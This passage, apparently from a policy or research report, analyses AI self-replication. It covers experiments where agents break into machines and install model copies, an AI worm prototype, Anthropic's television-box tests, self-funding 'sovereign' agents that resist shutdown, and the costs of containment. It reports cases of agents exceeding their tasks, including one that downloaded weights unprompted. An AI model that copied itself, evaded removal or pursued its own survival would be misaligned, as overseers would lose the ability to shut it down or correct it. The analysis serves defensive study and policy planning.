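| RepliBench | Tested separately | Tested separately | Tested separately | Tested separately |
| Pan and colleagues | Supplied | Access supplied | Tested | Separate shutdown scenario |
| Air and colleagues, open models | Supplied | Planted weakness | Tested | Not tested |
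| Air and colleagues, closed models | Another model's weights supplied | Planted weakness | Tested with those weights | Not tested |

Obtaining the weights is hardly an obstacle for open-weight models. In some of the Palisade runs, most often with Opus 4.6, the agent worked out that the Qwen weights were available on Hugging Face and downloaded them without anyone suggesting it. A closed model trying to copy its own weights would have to defeat its developer's security. None of these studies shows a closed model copying its weights out of a real company's systems.

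### Worms that carry instructions or weights

A computer worm is a program that copies itself from machine to machine without human input. In June 2026 a Toronto-led team presented a prototype that used AI. *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm* (Mogensen, 2026) describes it as learning while it spreads. Its makers told Mogensen that it could help people prepare for such attacks. *'You can't patch your way out of it'* (Page, 2026) emphasises that AI could take over decisions that human hackers normally make during an attack, and that the prototype was cheap, though some experts saw no reason to panic.

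Earlier worms follow instructions that a person wrote in advance, but this one can adapt. A fixed program stops when it meets a machine its author did not prepare for, whereas an AI agent may find another way in, so fixing one flaw may not stop it. The prototype was only a demonstration by its authors and does not establish how often such a worm would succeed against defended networks.

Instructions can also spread between AI systems without the model weights being copied. Air and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Cohen and colleagues in which a malicious prompt passed between applications built on AI models, because each application read the text and reproduced it. In September 2026 OpenAI reported instructions that copied themselves between simulated agents. The text takes almost no space, and the agents it reaches already have computing power and permissions. A provider that hosts all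 the models reading the text can search for it in one place, but no one could do that if the instructions spread among privately run models.

### Fifteen television boxes

Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous abilities, asked whether a worm could carry its own model and run it on cheap household devices instead of data-centre chips. Zhou and Freeman published the results on 12 October 2026 in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*. They ran several separate experiments, which headlines tended to treat as one.

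In one experiment, researchers bought 15 off-brand Android television boxes for about $55 each and divided Google's Gemma4-26B-A4B, a 26-billion-parameter model, among them. Each box held two layers of the model, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Anthropic alerte sur des IA capables de se copier seules* (2026). Together the boxes produced 0.39 tokens a second. At that speed, a hypothetical 20,000-token reply would take about 14 hours, and an agent often needs many such replies to finish one task. The researchers set up the boxes themselves, so the experiment shows that this hardware can run a fairly capable model but doesn't show that a model could take over the hardware.

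The team also tested whether Qwen3.5-9B, which has 9 billion parameters, could get a model running on different types of hardware. It succeeded on eight of nine, from small developer boards to an Apple computer and a data-centre server. It had to work out how to use unfamiliar machines, which an ordinary worm cannot do.

In another test, the researchers put an agent on one of eight simulated Android devices in Google's cloud, none of which had a password, to see whether it could spread to the others. GLM-5.2, the Chinese open-weight model that AISI had compared with closed ones, reached all eight in four of five trials and seven in the fifth. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers*, no other open-weight model in the test could complete the sequence unless GLM-5.2 directed it. Zhou and Freeman say that GLM-5.2 "and stronger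 models" can complete it in their simplified tests.

GLM-5.2 installed a far smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, on each simulated device instead of copying itself. GLM-5.2 has 744 billion parameters and takes up more than a terabyte, too much for the devices to hold, so it ran on a separate server. In a real network, whoever controlled that server could have stopped the whole spread by switching it off. The worm in this experiment therefore had a central point to shut down, and such worms are frightening because they lack one.

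Tom's Hardware concludes that Anthropic has not shown a small model replicating independently across consumer devices. The researchers agree that the smallest model able to replicate reliably is still too large for the devices, according to La Nouvelle Tribune. They also call the result an upper bound on real-world success because the devices had no password protection.

In a further test, copies inherited notes from earlier attempts. Scripps News' *AI could soon spread through cheap smart devices, Anthropic warns* reports that success rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones. The 84% comes from the best generation, so it may partly reflect luck. If the effect is real, defenders can rely less on flaws shared by copies with the same weights, because those copies could pass on ways round a defence that stopped earlier generations.

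### Has the forecast come true?

Zhou and Freeman forecast that if small models keep improving at their historical rate, they will match GLM-5.2's success in the simplified test by the end of 2026, and that small replicators "may be possible soon after". The Reuters report in The Straits Times, *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres*, gave a stronger version of the forecast, in which small models would be able to replicate autonomously by the end of the year. A small model could meet Anthropic's forecast and still fail to get into a device with a password.

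No report had confirmed either version by November 2026. La Nouvelle Tribune still called the danger theoretical that month. In October the researchers had written, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator", according to NDTV's *Could AI Infect Your Smart TV?* The forecast's deadline has not yet passed, so it has not been refuted either.

Other evidence makes the date seem a little early but not unreasonable. GLM-5.2 matched a February 2026 model on AISI's short cyber tasks. Epoch AI measured a lag of up to a year for small models, so they would reach that level by about February 2027. The comparison is rough, because replication requires more than short cyber tasks and a television box is much weaker than a gaming graphics card.

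Bonifacic (2026), in *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, calls the threat less novel than it seems. The security expert Bruce Schneier told Scripps News that hackers already take over refrigerators and other appliances to mine Bitcoin or steal login details, and that AI changes the speed and scale. This is a fair point about the harm to device owners, but it does not settle the question of control. A person who runs a conventional network of hijacked devices can be arrested or decide to stop, whereas there might be nobody to arrest if an AI system directed its own copies.

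### How safety frameworks treat replication

The leading developers have published frameworks in which they list dangerous abilities and explain what they will do when a model acquires them. Pan and colleagues noted in March 2025 that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all treated self-replication as one of the most serious risks. At the time, OpenAI listed it as a critical risk under "model autonomy".

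Anthropic and OpenAI have both reduced the importance of autonomous replication in their safety frameworks, according to Air and colleagues. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy originally made replication a trigger for ASL-3, a stricter level of safeguards. The 2024 revision turned it into a checkpoint because Anthropic judged that the ability does not by itself require ASL-3, and the 2026 version removed it from the ASL-3 capability thresholds. OpenAI's revised Preparedness Framework moved replication from a tracked category to a research category, so it no longer affects whether OpenAI releases a model. Research categories cover areas that could cause severe harm but do not yet meet the criteria for tracking, such as being plausible and measurable.

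There is a reasonable case for the change. Replication does harm mainly through other abilities, such as hacking, which the frameworks still cover. A closed model cannot copy its weights unless it gets past the developer's security, so spending on that security reduces the risk whatever the model can do. And a threshold in one company's framework does not affect an agent that installs someone else's open-weight model, as Opus 4.6 did in the Palisade study.

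However, the evidence that models can replicate has grown stronger since the companies made these decisions. Scores on AISI's replication tests rose twelvefold, and Anthropic released Opus 4.6, with its 81% success rate, in February 2026, the same month that its revised policy took effect. Testing for the ability is also done per model, so a company saves little by leaving it out of its release decisions. Research continued after Anthropic dropped the threshold, and its own team published the television-box study eight months later. But without a threshold, a worrying result does not commit the company to any particular safeguard.

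Other developers have kept replication under formal review. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, February 2026), the Shanghai AI Laboratory's updated assessment of frontier risks, still covers self-replication.

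## Whether unauthorised copies could last, and the cost of stopping them

Some models can install working copies of a model on machines they have broken into, at least when the machines are easy targets. Premise 7 is that copies running without permission could last, and that stopping them would be costly. Whether they last depends on how fast they multiply compared with how fast people remove them, and the cost of stopping them depends heavily on how soon people start.

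### Growth and removal

Suppose that each unauthorised copy makes *b* new copies a day on average, and that defenders remove copies at a daily rate *d*, so that a copy lasts 1/*d* days on average. Starting from *N*₀ copies, the population after *t* days is

*N* = *N*₀ · e^((*b* − *d*)·*t*)

The reproduction number, *b*/*d*, is the average number of new copies each copy makes over its lifetime, where *b* is the daily rate of copying and *d* is the daily rate of removal. If *b* is 0.2 and *d* is 0.1, a copy lasts ten days on average and makes two others, and the population doubles about every seven days. Defenders can shrink the population without finding every copy at once, as long as they remove copies faster than new ones appear. If they raise *d* to 0.25 while *b* stays at 0.2, the population halves about every 14 days.

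Delay increases the number of removals needed. Thirty days of growth at *d* = 0.1 multiplies the population by e³, or about 20, so 50 copies become about 1,000. Clearing them then takes more than 1,000 removals, because the remaining copies keep reproducing during the removals. The total number of removals is *N*₀ · *d*/(*d* − *b*).

| Removal rate *d* | Reproduction number | Population | Removals to clear 50 copies | Removals to clear 1,000 copies |
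|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2 | Doubles every 7 days | Never cleared | Never cleared |
| 0.25 | 0.8 | Halves every 14 days | 250 | 5,000 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | Halves every 2.3 days | About 83 | About 1,670 |

Doubling the removal rate from 0.25 to 0.5 cuts the work by two-thirds.

In the formula, removals rise in step with the population, as they might if software on every machine did the removing. But people can remove only a limited number of copies a day. Suppose a team can remove 50 a day and nothing else removes any. Since 250 copies make 50 new ones a day, the team can shrink any population below 250, but any larger population will keep growing. Left alone, 50 copies would pass 250 in about eight days, so after a delay of just over a week the team may no longer be able to eliminate them.

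When there are few copies, luck also affects whether they last, which averages don't show. At *b* = 0.2 and *d* = 0.1, a single copy's line dies out half the time, because defenders happen to remove the early copies before they reproduce. The chance that ten separate lines all die out is about one in a thousand. So if one escaped copy's line dies out, that is weak evidence that the next one's will.

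The most important omission is that copies need machines, and only some machines will do. If there are *S* usable machines and copies compete for them, each copy's rate of reproduction falls to *b*(1 − *N*/*S*), and the population stops growing at

*N* = *S*(1 − *d*/*b*)

With 1,000 usable machines and the original rates, the population settles at 500. A machine that defenders clear but leave vulnerable returns to the supply. If they also fix the weakness, *S* shrinks with every removal and the population eventually dies out.

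### What is known about the two rates

Nobody has measured *b* or *d* for AI copies on the open internet. In experiments at Palisade Research, Air and colleagues had agents break into machines and copy a model onto them, and each replication took 30 to 60 minutes. They compare this with the ten days the median company takes to detect an intruder, according to a 2024 report by the security firm Mandiant, and conclude that copies would appear faster than responders could deal with them by hand.

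If half of all copies survived for ten days, *d* would be about 0.07, and the population would grow unless each copy took more than two weeks to make another. An hour of copying is well within that limit, but *b* also depends on how long the agent takes to find a vulnerable machine with a suitable GPU. Air and colleagues say that this search, which their tests left out, is probably the main bottleneck outside the laboratory. An agent that needs an hour to copy itself but a month to find a machine has a *b* of about 0.03, so its copies would die out even if defenders took ten days to notice them.

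The ten-day figure may also be wrong for replicating agents, because it covers ordinary intrusions, in which a person may sit quietly in a network. A replicating agent moves a very large file, keeps a GPU busy and starts a new server program, all of which Air and colleagues list as signs that defenders could watch for. They add that large transfers and busy GPUs are routine at companies that work on machine learning, which are also the companies most likely to own suitable machines. Defenders who notice an agent still have to remove it.

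*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, by Guan, Blanchard and colleagues in the Toronto-led team that built the prototype worm, measured the worm's growth, though only in a closed network. The team released it 15 times onto 33 virtual machines that imitated a company's servers, workstations and small devices. On average, it copied itself to 20.4 of them in a week and took about five days to reach half. Growth was roughly linear from the start, at about three machines a day, and slowed as the easy targets ran out. Each copy therefore reproduced more slowly as copies multiplied, presumably because more of them were trying the same few machines.

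That is slow for a worm. In 2017, WannaCry encrypted hundreds of thousands of systems within days by repeating a fixed attack. The Toronto prototype had to call its model hundreds of times for each target to look around, choose a method and write the attack. Guan and colleagues expect this to get faster as hardware and models improve. But the test conditions favoured the worm. Every machine had at least one planted weakness, the network had no antivirus software or active firewall, and nobody was trying to remove copies, so *d* was zero.

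A public simulator that Palisade built from its own measurements gives much higher numbers. The Decoder's *AI agents that hack computers and replicate themselves* reports a scenario in which Claude Opus produced 13,000 copies in twelve hours, a doubling every 53 minutes. Another twelve hours at the same pace would give 169 million copies, but the classes of data-centre GPU that Guan and colleagues used have shipped only in the millions. The simulator's assumption of an unlimited supply of targets would therefore fail within a day.

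Palisade's researchers call the scenario an upper limit and say that hardened defences would stop most attempts immediately. The scenario may also deserve less weight because the copies that Opus installed ran Qwen, which was much worse at the task. If the simulator assigns each copy Opus's success rate, it models copies more capable than those the experiments produced.

### Copies that pay their way

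An agent that does not steal hardware has to rent it, which takes money. In 2024 METR introduced the "rogue replication" threat model, which Air and colleagues summarise as autonomous agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) sets out the economics. It defines a self-sovereign agent as a lasting AI system that gets and spends its own resources and runs without continuing human involvement. In its account, agents become harder to stop in stages.

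At the lowest stage a person supplies the accounts and the computing power, and can end the agent by withdrawing them. At the next stage the agent earns enough to cover its costs, which means that

*E*[*R*] ≥ *C*_inf + *C*_tool + *C*_cloud + *C*_tx + *C*_retry

The left side is expected revenue over some period. The right side is the cost of running the model, outside tools, servers and storage, payment fees, and failed attempts. An agent whose revenue covers these costs still runs in one place, so its host can shut it down however much money it has. It overcomes this obstacle when it can start new instances elsewhere faster than people take them down, which is the condition *b* > *d*. At the final stage, it also changes its methods as markets and defences change.

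Qu and colleagues cite an agent that generated more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week, and a model that costs roughly a dollar an hour to run, according to its developer, MiniMax. Combining the two gives a rough estimate of *b*. Running the agent around the clock would cost $168 a week, leaving a surplus of $32. The agent would need a little over five weeks to save the first week's costs of a second copy, so *b* would be about 0.027 a day, and copies would have to survive for an average of 37 days to replace themselves. Renting hardware to run the weights directly would cost more. Air and colleagues give cloud prices of $1 to $2 an hour for the single GPU that their smaller models used and $5 to $8 for the pair that the larger one needed. At $5 an hour, the agent would lose $640 a week.

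The answer depends heavily on income. An agent that earned $10 an hour and still cost a dollar could pay for nine more copies every week. The $200 figure comes from one person's LinkedIn post. Qu and colleagues acknowledge that existing benchmarks test agents on isolated tasks, so the results show little about whether agents could stay in business for months. Online platforms check identities and ban automated accounts, and other people would try to trick the agents out of their money.

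Success would also shrink the surplus that agents need to copy themselves. Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, expects so many agents to compete for online piecework that they bid its price down to what they need to keep running. This is Hanson's argument about copied lawyers, applied to agents that nobody employs. An agent earning only its running costs can't fund a new copy, so honest work could support only a limited population. Ball worries that crime often pays better, and he guesses that many of these agents would commit or assist it. Qu and colleagues expect agents whose makers intended no harm to drift in a similar direction if they adjust their methods to whatever earns most.

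Ball calls running costs the only limit on copying that is intrinsic to AI and says people and institutions will have to create most of the others.

A report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, distinguishes "persistent" agents from "sovereign" ones, according to Digi24's *Agenții AI care scapă de sub control*. The report's author, Ben Hayum, calls the agents that attacked real organisations in the summer of 2026 persistent. He reserves "sovereign" for agents that pursue their own survival, obtain computing power, replicate and resist shutdown. An agent might become sovereign because someone tells it to survive, because its task is so long or difficult that it never finishes, or because it concludes that continuing to exist is the best way to do its job. Hayum's example of an early attempt at a sovereign agent is Conway, a platform launched in February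 2026 whose developers claimed to have made an AI that could support itself, reproduce and evolve without people. He notes that agents' abilities were limited then and have advanced considerably since.

Ball makes the same distinction about the break-in at Hugging Face. The agents did not copy their weights or try to buy computing power elsewhere, so as a last resort somebody could have unplugged OpenAI's machines.

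Qu and colleagues call self-sovereign agents a near-term possibility. Hayum wants the United States to prepare in case prevention fails. Ball says such agents are inevitable, and reports meeting people, some of them wealthy, who intend to release them. That is good reason to expect attempts, but less reason to expect large populations of these agents. Ball thinks there may be comparatively few if operating independently turns out not to be worthwhile.

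The cost of control depends more on how many agents there are than on whether any exist. Qu and colleagues warn that central control by cloud providers and governments "affects prevalence, not existence". But if providers keep the population at a few dozen, a small permanent effort can deal with it. Qu and colleagues reply that even rare agents could do great harm, as early malware did. That is true, but it does not make each copy more expensive to remove.

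### Whether a new infection is free

Copies on stolen machines do not need to break even, because someone else pays for the computing. Guan and colleagues therefore claim that "the attacker's marginal cost per new infection is zero", and that this creates a destabilising asymmetry between attackers and defenders.

The owner of the machine pays instead. At the rental prices above, a copy that takes over one data-centre GPU uses $24 to $48 worth of capacity a day, so a thousand copies would use $24,000 to $48,000 worth a day, not counting the cost of removing them. The attacker's spending can be close to zero, but Guan and colleagues' main experiments did not test this. They had only 30 GPUs and wanted to run several networks at once, so they ran all the worm's reasoning on their own pool. A separate test found that the worm could set up its model on a seized GPU machine and start a new copy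 there in 69% of 32 attempts. They acknowledge that an attacker starting from a single GPU might spread the worm more slowly than their results suggest.

The supply of GPUs would then limit growth. Only five of the 33 machines in their network counted as GPU machines. The worm used the others to reach further targets, but copies on those machines had to send their prompts to a machine that could run the model. If 20 copies share five GPUs and each target takes hundreds of calls, the copies have to wait for the model, and infecting another workstation without a GPU adds little speed.

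Calling the attack free also leaves out some of the attacker's costs. Writing the harness, which Guan and colleagues consider more important than the model, is a fixed cost. Each infection also uses a stolen GPU that the attacker could have used to earn money in another way, and adds to the risk of discovery. An attacker who cares about profit would count these costs even though they don't show up as spending.

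Ordinary worms already spread at almost no cost per machine, as Guan and colleagues say. But adapting an attack to its target used to require paid experts, which made sense only for valuable targets. An AI worm adapts its attacks without experts, so less valuable machines become worth attacking too. The prototype also used public advisories to exploit three flaws disclosed after the model's training ended. Defenders therefore have less time between the announcement of a flaw and the first attacks.

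The costs for defenders can be enormous. NotPetya, another 2017 worm, caused over $10 billion in damage, and WannaCry disrupted the UK's National Health Service. But both worms used a vulnerability for which a patch had been available for months. A patch, like a model, costs almost nothing to copy, but defenders must pay to test and install it on each machine, and in 2017 many organisations had not done so. The asymmetry that Guan and colleagues describe comes mostly from this labour, so it is smaller where machines update themselves.

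### Who can stop which copies

Three kinds of unauthorised copy differ in who holds the off switch.

| Kind of copy | What limits its numbers | Who can stop it | What stopping it takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights on rented hardware | The agent's income | The hardware provider | Closing an account |
| Weights on seized devices | The supply of weakly defended machines that can run the model | Each device's owner | Finding, cleaning and repairing every device |
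| Instruction files run through paid access to a model | The agent's income and its accounts | The company that runs the model | Closing accounts, or searching all sessions for the instructions |

Copies on rented machines are the easiest to stop once someone identifies them. Palisade's chain crossed four countries, but its four machines came from three hosting companies. A hosting company can switch off its own customer's machine in another country under its terms of service, without asking a court, so if the agents had rented all four machines, those three companies could have ended the chain. Police might have more difficulty because each country has its own courts, and The Decoder reports that the researchers think such a chain would be a jurisdictional nightmare.

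Seized devices are the worst case because nobody has authority over all of them. A thousand hijacked servers may belong to several hundred organisations, each of which has to find out that its servers were hijacked. Many owners of cheap household devices would never check. Internet providers and manufacturers can help, but they have to act through equipment they don't own. On present evidence, the devices with careless owners are also too weak to run a capable model quickly, as with Anthropic's television boxes.

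An agent that consists of instruction and memory files can copy itself to any computer with an internet connection, without a large transfer or a GPU, so it could reproduce much faster than an agent that has to copy its weights. But it depends completely on the company that runs the model, which can close its accounts. The company can also train or configure the model to refuse the instructions. Because this control applies to the whole model, it would stop every copy at once.

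If many firms host the same open-weight model, each can stop only its own share of the copies. Payment is another complication, because some services sell access to many companies' models and accept cryptocurrency, according to Qu and colleagues. The model's developer may then see the reseller as its customer and have to ask the reseller to act. This could be tedious, judging by Anthropic's experience with distillation, in which resellers replaced banned accounts with new ones. But a reseller has a strong reason to cooperate if it would lose its whole supply for failing to police its customers.

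### What the countermeasures cost

In the growth model, a countermeasure can lower *b*, raise *d* or shrink the supply of machines *S*.

| Countermeasure | Its cost grows with | Copies it reaches | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Securing devices | Devices, or device models if the maker does the work | Seized devices | Lowers *b* and *S* |
| Customer checks | New customers of hardware providers | Rented hardware | Lowers *b* |
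| Revoking access | Accounts | Rented hardware and paid access | Raises *d* |
| Cross-border takedowns | Operations | Mainly seized devices that depend on a few servers | Raises *d* sharply for a time |

Defenders can stop the spread without securing every machine. If copies look for targets at random and defenders secure a share *s* of the machines, *b* falls to *b*(1 − *s*), and growth stops when *s* reaches 1 − *d*/*b*. At the original rates, that is half the machines. With a reproduction number of 5, it would be 80%. Vaccination stops an epidemic in the same way, but the protection is less certain here because an AI worm may find another way into a machine that resisted its first attempt.

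The spending would also protect against human criminals, who already exploit the same weaknesses, so only part of it should be counted as a cost of controlling AI. Guan and colleagues recommend dividing networks into small segments, requiring proof of identity for each request, and using AI to find weaknesses before attackers do. Their test network was a worst case for segmentation, since every machine could reach every other.

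The owner of an infected television box may notice nothing worse than a slow picture, and has little reason to spend an evening securing it when the benefit goes to other people. Manufacturers are better placed to act, because giving every box its own password and automatic updates at the factory protects every unit sold. The decision is then made once per model instead of once per device, but a cheap brand will probably not pay for these protections unless the law or a large retailer requires them.

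Customer checks cost little compared with the rentals they cover. Ball argues in Hyperdimensional that nobody should have an anonymous account with access to large-scale computing, although he wants to protect anonymous speech. Providers could check only accounts that rent a GPU for more than a few days. This would catch most of the relevant customers, because a copy that runs its own weights at a useful speed needs a GPU more or less continuously, and it would spare a student who rents one for an afternoon. If the check cost $20, it would add 6 to 12% to the first week's rent on a single data-centre GPU at Palisade's prices, and nothing afterwards. Checks in one country may send agents to providers in another, but having fewer and more expensive providers still lowers *b*.

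The CNAS report recommends new laws on identity checks, cybersecurity and payments, according to Novosti's *Najveći rizik AI su agenti koji teže sopstvenom opstanku bez nadzora*. Payments matter because an agent must pay its host to stay on its servers. Qu and colleagues suggest that courts should be able to freeze or seize an agent's funds. They also note that if copies share a wallet with their maker, the maker can stop them by emptying it. Developers might accept this arrangement because it also lets them collect the profits.

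Ball wants a more ambitious system in which every agent carries a permanent identifier. Most identifiers would point to a responsible person. Agents without an owner could register too, and would keep access to lawful markets as long as they behaved. He opposes a complete ban on such agents, which he compares to the war on drugs, because it would leave them only illegal work. His argument depends on agents responding to incentives and on lawful work paying enough to attract them, but he also expects that work to provide only bare subsistence. The scheme would be expensive because it works only if sellers check identifiers in every transaction, and he says nobody is close to building it. It would still give sellers a reason to look more closely at any customer without an identifier.

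Liability costs the public little, but it works only against people who can be identified. Hayum wants those who build and release sovereign agents to be liable for the harm the agents cause. Qu and colleagues doubt that this would deter people who act from ideology or malice. It should work better on companies, which have assets to lose and can spend more on containing their agents. It may also deter ordinary criminals, who risk prison. Experts told Live Science that they worried more about cybercriminals using agents than about AI acting alone.

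Hayum and Ball disagree over publishing open model weights. The CNAS report recommends that the United States lead an international effort to limit it. Ball thinks no ban would prevent self-sovereign agents and that people may need more open models to defend themselves. A limit could lower *b* only for models that nobody has downloaded yet.

### Takedowns and the record of botnets

When prevention fails, someone has to find the copies and remove them. The nearest precedent is the botnet, a network of hijacked machines that take orders from an operator. Police and security firms have usually attacked the systems that send the orders, because that is much less work than cleaning each machine. In January 2021 authorities in eight countries took over the servers that ran Emotet, one of the largest botnets, which cut its operators off from the infected machines. By November the operators had begun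 to rebuild it. The WannaCry worm largely stopped spreading after a researcher registered a web address that it checked before running.

Both successes relied on something that every infected machine had in common. An AI worm may or may not have such a shared target. Anthropic's test with simulated Android devices had one, a single server. Guan and colleagues designed their prototype so that each seized GPU machine could host its own model, and they conclude that it has no single point of control. But on their network, infected machines without GPUs depended on those that had them, so isolating five machines would have left the other copies unable to reason. Finding these five first takes much less work than cleaning every infected machine, and a busy GPU that answers requests from all over the network is fairly conspicuous.

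Copies that each carry everything they need would be harder to remove. Air and colleagues found that their agents moved the weights by different methods and configured each new copy differently, so a rule that recognises one copy may miss the next. Responders would have to clean machines almost one at a time. If each machine takes a technician four hours at $30 an hour, the 250 removals in the earlier example cost $30,000 and the 5,000 removals after a month's delay cost $600,000. Neither figure is large for a government, and finding the staff is a bigger problem. A removal rate of 0.25 against 1,000 copies means removing 250 on the first day, which takes 125 technicians. A standing team of 25 could remove 50.

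These technicians would also need permission to work on machines in many countries. Police forces that already cooperated needed long preparation to take down Emotet, and a population that doubles in a week does not leave time for that. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of an exercise at the research organisation RAND, in which participants played senior American officials who had to recommend a response to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Such rehearsals are inexpensive, as are advance agreements about who may shut down what. But a standing team of twenty-five technicians at $240 a day costs about $2.2 million a year, several times the price of the delayed clean-up, even in years when nothing escapes.

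On these numbers, a country that considered only wages would wait. But the comparison leaves out the damage that copies do while they run, which for NotPetya was thousands of times the cost of such a team. It also leaves out the risk that the clean-up fails because there are more copies than the technicians can remove. Companies whose models escape and people who release agents deliberately would bear little of either cost, so without liability or public money, perhaps no one would have a reason to pay for the team.
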